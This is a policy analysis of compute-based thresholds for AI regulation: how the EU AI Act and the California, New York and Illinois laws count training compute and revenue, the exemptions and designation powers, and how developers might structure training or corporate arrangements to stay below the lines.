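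The Commission counts the training behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model, so developers can't get below the 10^25 line by splitting training between a small model and an expanded version of it. If the small model takes 7 × 10^24 operations and the expanded one takes another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.3 × 10^25. But if expansion halves the compute for a model that would otherwise have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations, the total is 8 × 10^24 and the model is below the line. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or even 2 × 10^24. That would treat one efficient training method as a loophole but not others, which would give developers a reason to choose a method for its legal treatment.

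**Heavier inference** means using more compute when a model is run, often to generate many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 100 times the training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times. These estimates rest mainly on a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. They also add data from repeated-sampling experiments. On one coding benchmark, 1,000 times more inference compute had the same effect as over 100 times more training compute.

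As of September 2026, the EU threshold still did not count inference once a model was in use, and neither did the revoked US threshold (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). Pistillo and Villalobos would convert inference above the normal amount into its training equivalent and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the normal inference would then count as a model of 10^26. But the developer often doesn't decide how much inference a customer buys, so the same model could be below the line for one customer and above it for another.

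Cost limits the use of this gap more than the law does. A developer saves on training once but pays for extra inference with every answer, and Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this may make the method uneconomic. It would better suit someone who wants a few very good answers, such as a research laboratory or an attacker looking for a software flaw, than a company serving millions of users.

Most of these figures come from models older than today's reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos mention OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, only in a footnote, as a sign that inference might become more important. The EU rule counts the compute used for this reinforcement learning but not the compute used to produce the long answers. Extra inference probably helps reasoning models differently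 from older models, which simply made repeated attempts, so the earlier estimates of how much training it can replace may be too high or too low. Ansari's example of a capability that needs 10^24 training operations instead of 10^26 is an illustration and doesn't update those estimates. There is good evidence that inference can replace some training, but only weak evidence of how much.

### Measuring compute and deciding when to notify

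The Commission lets providers estimate compute from the chips they used or from the model's design. An official checking a US report might use the first method. For many language models, the second means applying the usual formula based on parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold.

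A comparison of the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's data found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If a provider gets 9 × 10^24 from the formula and 1.26 × 10^25 from its chips, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the line. The Commission's rule lets the provider choose the formula and stay below the line, provided it believes that figure. But if the hardware figure were correct, the reported one would be outside the 30% margin. A provider with its own logs should be able to estimate compute more accurately than the comparison suggests.

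A second figure would also give officials a way to check the first. Hardware records include nearly all the work the chips did, so a total far above the formula's result could mean the provider omitted compute used for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. It could equally reflect failed experiments, which the provider is allowed to leave out. Hardware records don't show which explanation is correct, so each exclusion weakens the check and makes officials rely more on the provider's own records.

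Developers also use lower-precision numbers to speed up training. The Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not lower a developer's total. Models with one-bit parameters are harder to classify because they replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. The Commission's rule seems to forbid adjusting the total for energy use, but a developer could still argue about which steps are floating-point operations.

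The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues reason that nobody commits millions of dollars' worth of computing without a plan, so a developer should know whether it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts. They recommend that the company send a first notice when it commits the computing, which they put at three to four weeks before the start. This notice would state the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the planned duration and the basic design of the model. A fuller report would follow after training, and another once the model was final.

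This works well when pre-training alone exceeds the line. In the example with three stages, pre-training ends at 6 × 10^24 operations, and the total passes 10^25 only when reinforcement learning is two-thirds complete. A developer that planned all three stages from the start should have notified the Commission before training began. If it had planned only 1.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning and doubled that after good early results, it might learn of its new duties shortly before release. A developer that wants to delay notification therefore has a reason to leave its later stages formally undecided.

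### The cost of a longer rule

The AI Act sets a single number for the presumption, but applying it requires definitions of synthetic data, experiments, parent models and public access. The annex combines a broad principle with a list of examples, much as Braithwaite proposed for tax. The principle makes the rule harder to evade, because a new technique that improves the model counts even if it isn't listed. It also makes the total harder to predict, because the provider has to judge whether a piece of work "contributed" to the model's capabilities.

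Measuring compute should add little work for providers. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, supports compute as a measure partly because providers already have to track it to calculate energy consumption. Working out which compute counts takes more effort, because energy records don't show whether a chip was generating useful training data or running a failed experiment.

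To reduce this work, Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks for the details. They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. The loss matters more for models close to the line. In the example, synthetic data makes up 18% of the total, and leaving it out would bring the model down to 9 × 10^24, below the line, and so remove all of its extra duties.

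Changes to the rule can also create problems. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change, so a developer might choose a technique because its compute does not count, then learn before release that it does. Erben and colleagues also worry that each new definition will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, which would make cumulative compute a "perpetual regulatory challenge".

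These burdens fall mainly on providers near the line. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it in pre-training alone, so its classification doesn't depend on how anyone counts synthetic data. A provider that expects to land at 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 can avoid the dispute by notifying the Commission and accepting the duties, though this is easier for a large company than for a small one. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 to leave out older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The same counting problems would arise at 10^26, but they would affect fewer developers, most of which would have more staff to handle them.

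The longer rule is probably justified for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. Both can now account for a substantial share of total compute, and if only pre-training counted, a developer could move as much work as it liked into later stages. Counting compute is much less useful against distillation and heavy inference, because the missing computation took place in another model or will take place after release. In those cases, the Commission can instead use its power to designate a model below the threshold.

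## The EU AI Act: several lines, exemptions and a power to designate

Under the AI Act, a provider's duties depend on how much compute the provider used, what the model produces, who first trained the model, how the provider licenses it and what the European Commission decides about it, including whether to designate it. The table sets out these rules, following the Act and the Commission's guidelines.

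| Provision | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates text or speech, or turns text into images or video | Technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Open-source exemption | Free licence, published parameters, no charge and no systemic risk | No documentation duties and, for foreign providers, no EU representative |
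| Systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with the extra duties on safety and security |
| Notification | The provider crosses 10^25 or learns that it will | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| One-third rule | Another company modifies a model with more than a third of its original training compute | The modifier becomes a provider as well |
| Rebuttal | The provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk | The extra duties end if the Commission agrees |
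| Designation | The Commission finds capabilities or impact equal to those of the most advanced models | The extra duties apply even below 10^25 |

Only the 10^25 threshold and the procedures around it are in the Act itself. The Commission added the 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule in its guidelines, so it can change both on its own. It calls both "indicative". A model can cross such a threshold and still fall outside the rules, or stay below it and fall inside.

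### The lower threshold and the open-source exemption

The threshold of 10^23 operations is a proxy for "significant generality", a term the Act uses to define a general-purpose model but does not explain. According to a recital, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data have this generality. By the usual formula, training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because its examples of models below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not want to cover.

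The test for whether a model is general-purpose is easy to apply to a chatbot, and a Commission spokesperson called it fairly straightforward in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Other cases depend on more than compute. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 operations, because it does just one thing, while an unusually versatile model is covered even below 10^23.

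The lower tier makes the upper one easier to enforce. Every general-purpose provider must document the computational resources and energy used in training, and the European Commission can ask to see that documentation. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to notify anyone, but its records must show how close it came to the upper tier. The revoked US order had no such lower tier for ordinary language models.

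Open-source developers are exempt from keeping that record. They publish the model's parameters and design instead, so an official who also knows the number of training tokens can estimate the compute. The exemption ends when a model falls into the systemic-risk class. Crossing the 10^25 threshold therefore adds more duties for open-source developers than for others, because they take on the documentation duties as well as the systemic-risk ones.

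In the earlier inequality, the cost of restructuring is high for a company that releases a model openly just to avoid paperwork, because it has to give the model away. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including for profit. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large customers to buy a separate licence does not qualify. The provider may sell optional support but may not offer the model only on its own website with paid access or advertisements. It also still has to publish the training summary and follow a copyright policy.

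### Modifying another company's model

Suppose one company trains a base model with 3 × 10^25 operations and another modifies it. The second company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than 10^25 operations, a third of the compute used to train the original. Because the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the second company must then notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties. If its modification takes 9 × 10^24 operations, it has none of these duties. When the base model is not in the systemic-risk class, a company whose modification exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes.

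The Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have covered small changes to big models and missed large changes to small ones. The Commission expects the rule to apply to few companies at present. Even DeepSeek's work on R1 after pre-training, which reportedly used about 20% of the total compute, would have fallen below the one-third limit if an outside company had done it, since it equals only a quarter of the compute used in the original training. The one-third limit is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. One small model's mathematics score rose by 23 percentage points after extra training that used 2% as much compute as the original training.

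The guidelines have no rule for adding up compute across a chain of modifiers. If three unrelated companies modify the same base model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations, they add 2.7 × 10^25 in total, nine-tenths of the 3 × 10^25 used in the original training, and none becomes a provider. It is also unclear whether the second company's "original model" is the base model or the modified version it received. If it is the modified version, the limit rises along the chain, to 1.3 × 10^25 for the second company and 1.6 × 10^25 for the third.

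A single modification can also carry a model over the systemic-risk threshold without giving anyone the extra duties. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The first company has no extra duties because it stayed below the threshold, and the second has none because it used less than a third of the original compute.

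A developer would find it hard to exploit this on purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of Obligations for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third rule applies only to downstream companies, and that any later training by the original provider belongs to the same model. Under the guidelines, work done on the provider's behalf also counts as the provider's, and control over the weights is an important sign of whose work it is. A developer that split its training among affiliates or contractors would therefore still have to count all of it. Truly independent companies escape this rule, but they have little reason to coordinate. If the Commission knew about the chain, it could also treat the last company as a provider on the grounds that the model has changed significantly.

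Often the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For the base model of 3 × 10^25, the limit falls from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. For a base model of 9 × 10^24, it falls from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 90.

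This fallback prevents a modifier from benefiting by not asking. It also penalizes customers for a supplier's secrecy and rewards a high estimate of the base model's compute. A modifier that estimates 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25 raises its own limit by 30%, which may be within the margin of error that the Commission allows.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider that crosses 10^25 can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, based on benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of those results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not qualify a model for removal from the class, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. A provider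 that wins must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse a decision that was based on misleading information.

Allowing rebuttal should weaken the incentive to stop just short of the threshold. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. A provider at 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a reasonable case for rebuttal once its rivals have passed 10^26, so it has less reason to cut its training compute to stay below the threshold. However, the provider supplies most of the evidence, and it is easier to produce a poor benchmark score than a good one.

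The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that is as capable or influential as the leading ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

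A developer that lawfully stays below 10^25 faces no fine for doing so. But if the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer has paid for the avoidance and still has the duties. With q as the chance of designation, avoidance pays when

(1 − q) × D > L + R

where D, L and R are again the cost of the duty, the lost capability and the cost of restructuring. For the invented developer from the first section, with a duty worth $60 million and avoidance costs of $10 million, avoidance would stop paying only if q exceeded five in six. For a duty worth $15 million, a chance of one in three would be enough.

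Designation removes the gain from avoidance only if it is both likely and quick. A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider that crossed 10^25 and hid it has had those duties since the crossing and can also be fined. If designation is certain but comes after the developer has saved half of the $60 million, avoidance still leaves it $20 million better off.

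The power to designate may also miss a developer that trims its training run to stay below the threshold. A designated model must match the most advanced models, and one trained in the ordinary way with 9.5 × 10^24 operations is unlikely to match rivals trained with ten times as much. Stronger candidates are models that gained their abilities through distillation or other methods that the compute count leaves out. The Commission may have another way to cover distillation, because it considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. A large model that a company keeps in-house to train a smaller one for sale arguably meets that description. If so, the larger model would have the extra duties even though the smaller one stays below the threshold.

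This discretion makes the law less predictable. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models match "the most advanced", a standard that it expects to change. A developer at 8 × 10^24 operations with an unusually good training method may know its exact compute but not whether it will have the extra duties next year. It cannot be fined for failing to meet those duties before designation, so the uncertainty mostly affects its planning and budget.

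### ESM3: a model below the threshold

The best test of the designation power so far is an argument about ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that EvolutionaryScale should have the systemic-risk duties because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

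Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so only designation by the Commission could bring it into that class. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 meets the compute criterion for a general-purpose model but not the other criterion, because it produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates, not human language. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

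The Act is more ambiguous. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, the size that the recital associates with generality. Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which would be odd if no model that works only with them could qualify. Another recital lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. But the Act's examples of general-purpose models produce text, audio, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated" at present. They want the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, designate the model and then revise the guidelines. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on generality, which would be more robust but slower.

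The guidelines do, however, allow for a model that fails the 10^23 test but can, exceptionally, perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The dispute therefore depends on whether designing proteins, predicting their structure and identifying their function are distinct tasks or parts of one narrow task.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the compute figure to the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, but by the usual formula that version would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need about 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure probably belongs to it. The smallest version worries Qureshi and colleagues most, and it is the only one that anyone can download. Its training compute was probably well below 10^23, in which case it would fail both parts of the general-purpose test. The largest version is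 available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

The largest ESM3 model would have been at about ten times the revoked US order's biological threshold of 10^23, and the small one would have been below it. The EU scheme has more tiers and allows more discretion than the order did, but it may not cover either version, because the Commission can use its discretion only on models that pass the language test. EvolutionaryScale was not gaming that test, which the Commission published a year after the company described ESM3 in July 2024.

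### The rules in operation

The Commission made its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained the power to impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

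Arab 48 points out that a request is not a finding of breach, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission asked how companies had counted their compute. The Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications or rebuttals, or any designation under the AI Act. It designated ChatGPT in 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, whose threshold is based on user numbers, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

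One exemption gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines extend it to a model's entire lifecycle. Since a provider's later development counts as part of the same model, a developer could keep training an old model instead of starting a new one and argue that the 2027 deadline still applies.

None of the studies of the EU thresholds discussed so far documents a developer deliberately staying below a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mentions only the possibility that the rules will make companies less willing to release models above the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to detect bunching below the threshold, because notifications go to the Commission and developers below 10^25 don't send any. The Commission could look for it by requesting documentation from every provider with a model between, say,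 5 × 10^24 and 10^25.

Public estimates show that the systemic-risk class is growing quickly. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The forecast whose medians appeared in the first section gives a 90% range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It assumes that the total compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The true numbers could be higher because the underlying database includes only notable models, though some of these models will never reach the EU market, so the number with EU duties could be lower.

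### Whether to raise the threshold

People with different aims agree that the 10^25 threshold is out of date. France and Germany want a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supports a revision, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. Erben and colleagues, as noted earlier, recommended 10^26.

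Even if the threshold were raised tenfold, on the median forecast it would still cover about half as many models as the current one by the end of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also examines a moving threshold, one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Developers would find it harder to game because they couldn't know in advance exactly where it would be. But honest developers couldn't plan for it either, and their duties would depend on a compute figure that a rival may keep secret.

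Other critics doubt that a better number would solve the problem. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a compute threshold can miss small models built into critical infrastructure and cover large ones that few institutions rely on. They would define systemic risk by how failures spread, as financial regulators do. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, ask the Commission to reconsider compute as a measure because distillation and specialised small models are weakening its link to risk. Their project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents. Both criticisms concern which models the law should cover, and neither offers a measure as easy to check or as hard to manipulate as compute.

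The Commission can change the number without new legislation. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when that is. It planned to brief the member states in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note later listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

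Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were about to cross it. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 before it settles the criteria for systemic risk, its power over models between 10^25 and 10^26 will rest largely on designation, and their developers will have little basis for predicting when to expect it.

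## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with revenue

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that keep the revoked federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations and add a second measure, the developer's annual revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. One with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

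According to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### How California arrived at two measures

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined compute with training cost instead of revenue. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *California Adopts Landmark AI Law* (Touma, 2025) uses the $100 million figure to describe the bill's scope. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model had separate thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Below those thresholds, the modified model counted as a derivative, and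 the original developer kept some responsibility for it.

The cost test would have weakened the compute test. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so the bill would have covered only models trained with at least about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing had halved, that effective threshold would have doubled to about 2.9 × 10^26 without any vote. Developers would also have estimated the cost themselves, using market prices at the start of training.

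Newsom objected that the bill covered large models regardless of their risk, and he asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), describes training compute as the most attractive measure of a model's cost but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. It generally advises against thresholds based on the developer's characteristics, such as its size. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’*, reports that the experts wanted regulators to consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", or its effects once people use it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed with the experts that different policies need different criteria.

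At the start of summer 2025, Wiener's second bill, SB 53, set something close to a uniform threshold. It covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and gave them all the same duties. The table shows how the scope changed.

| Bill | Who had duties | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, with separate thresholds for fine-tuned models | A state agency, for the compute figures, from 2027 |
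| SB 53, early July 2025 | Developers above 10^26 | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, after July amendments | Developers above 10^26 with revenue above $100 million | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, as enacted | Developers above 10^26, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature |

The revenue test was meant to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The committee's September analysis lists further changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also restored some duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

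The same round of amendments removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. The Attorney General would have had to aim for a simple definition that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify, and could not have added poorly resourced developers or those far behind the frontier without new legislation. Under the enacted law, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can change them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A developer planning a training run two years ahead can therefore rely on the current definition unless legislators vote to change it, but the state also can't close a loophole by regulation if a developer finds one.

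The enacted law also treats later training more simply than SB 1047 did, with no cost test and no separate threshold for fine-tuned models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds the compute from the original run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. This rule takes one sentence, far less than the European Commission's annex, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. If the developer in the three-stage EU example had used ten times as much compute at every stage, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method. If California leaves out the synthetic data, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the developer has no duties under SB 53.

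### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had its revenue test. The act applied to developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. It exempted academic research by accredited universities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, a much heavier duty than any in SB 53.

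Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, replacing a measure of training cost with one of revenue. The first version was better suited to covering developers with plenty of investment and no sales, because it was based on their spending.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three laws as one emerging framework, and John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups them by their rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A shared definition saves developers from calculating their status three times, but an arrangement that avoids large-developer status in one state will probably avoid it in all three. Developers have the strongest incentive to find one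 in Illinois, where the audits will make that status more expensive.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. For them, most of the new burden is having to keep promises they had made voluntarily.

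### Two ways out

A developer has the heavier duties only if it exceeds both thresholds, so it can escape them by getting below either one. Let a be the cost of getting below the compute threshold and b the cost of getting below the revenue threshold. Then

cost of escape if the law requires both = the smaller of a and b

cost of escape if either is enough = a + b

Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in capability by cutting a training run from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations, but could rearrange its revenue for $3 million. It could escape the heavier duties for $3 million, because they apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds. If exceeding either threshold triggered them, escaping would cost $103 million. Rearranging revenue doesn't remove the basic duties, which depend on compute alone.

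SB 53 limits such arrangements in several ways. It adds the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner. It covers a developer that has "initiated" training and intends to use enough compute, so the developer can't put off being covered until the run passes 10^26. It also tells courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes. This is the closest the law comes to a general anti-avoidance rule, though it gives courts a weaker basis for acting against avoidance than an explicit ban on arrangements made to stay below a threshold.

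The three invented developers below each have a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the compute threshold.

A developer with $480 million in revenue and an affiliate with $60 million have a combined revenue of $540 million, so the developer counts as large under SB 53. It can't avoid this by moving sales to another company in the group. But if $45 million of the affiliate's revenue comes from charging the developer for services, the group's sales to outsiders are only $495 million. SB 53 counts "annual gross revenues" and does not specify whether sales within a group are excluded, so the developer could argue for $495 million and the state for $540 million.

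The developer could also give up control of the affiliate, leaving $480 million in revenue. SB 53 doesn't define control or specify when to assess it. If the developer sells most of the affiliate in December, it's unclear whether the affiliate's revenue for that year still counts in January.

Delaying invoices works less well. To stay at $500 million, the developer would have to move $40 million from December to January. If its underlying revenue stayed at $540 million, it would begin the next year with that extra $40 million. It would then have to delay $80 million that year and $120 million the year after. It could probably stay at $500 million this way for one year, but not for many.

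**A developer with no revenue and $2 billion in investment.** This developer's training run cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's price for computing. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect employees who report dangers, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a short report with details such as the model's languages and intended uses. It isn't required to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk or to publish risk assessments.

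SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident. The Attorney General might be able to act against a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If this developer starts selling its model in February 2027 and earns $900 million by December, it becomes large on 1 January 2028. Until then, it can sell a frontier model for almost eleven months without the heavier duties. But developers know their status at the start of each year, which they would not under a test based on current revenue.

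An investor's revenue counts only if the investor is an affiliate. If a technology company with $50 billion in revenue controls the developer, the developer is large from the start. If the company instead holds only a 30% stake and has no other means of control, none of its revenue counts.

On the most natural reading, SB 53 does not cover a developer that adds a little training to another firm's model, even if that developer's revenue is in the billions. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". If the first firm used 2.97 × 10^26 operations and the second adds 3 × 10^24, at a cost of about $2 million, the combined total makes the result a frontier model, but the second firm used only about 1% of the compute. A court could instead count the original run toward the second firm's total, but that would also cover thousands of firms that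 make small adaptations.

The gap is wider for larger modifications. If the second firm added 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 1047 would have covered it, because that is three times the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The same addition would be below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 and just below the EU's one-third limit, which is 9.9 × 10^25 for this base model.

The same wording could let a corporate group avoid the threshold by splitting training between its companies. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own but doesn't expressly add their compute. If a parent company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary continues the training with another 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. A court applying the instruction on liberal interpretation would probably be sceptical of the argument that the model falls below the threshold. The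 European Commission's guidelines are clearer because they attribute work done on a provider's behalf to the provider.

### Joint ventures and research

A joint venture can put the compute in one company and the revenue in others. Suppose two companies, each with $10 billion in revenue, set up a venture to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and each owns half. If neither controls it, the venture has no affiliates and no revenue. It is then a frontier developer with only the basic duties, even though its owners sell the model to their own customers. The state could argue that the owners control the venture together, or that they initiated the training themselves. Each owner also has to share its most valuable model with a rival, which makes the arrangement commercially less attractive.

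Unlike the first version of New York's act, SB 53 has no exemption for universities. It counts revenue from any source, so a university with a large hospital could become a large frontier developer with its first frontier model, while a specialist AI laboratory with no sales would not. A developer doesn't need a transparency report to give a third party access to a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, because the law doesn't count that as deployment. This exclusion makes outside safety tests easier, but a developer could also try to apply it to a trial with thousands of users.

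Distillation has a similar effect. A large developer can train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it inside the company and sell a smaller model distilled from it with 2 × 10^25 operations. The smaller model needs no transparency report, but the developer must cover internal use of the larger one in its framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. California therefore has some oversight of what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" parent model, but only when the developer's revenue is above $500 million.

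### Arguments over the revenue test

The main argument for a revenue test is that it spares small firms. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, makes this argument, and SB 53's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A framework, regular assessments and the staff to maintain them cost much the same whatever a company's size, so an expense OpenAI would hardly notice could matter to a start-up. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the two thresholds together for giving the law a clear and narrow scope.

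Revenue is also easier to check than compute. Accountants audit it, tax authorities see it, and companies have other reasons to record it correctly. No outside auditor routinely checks a developer's count of training operations.

A company that can spend $70 million on computing for a single run has substantial resources, even if its revenue is low. SB 53 directs the annual review to keep the large-developer category aimed at "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources for laboratories funded by investors. Some federal proposals would count research spending instead.

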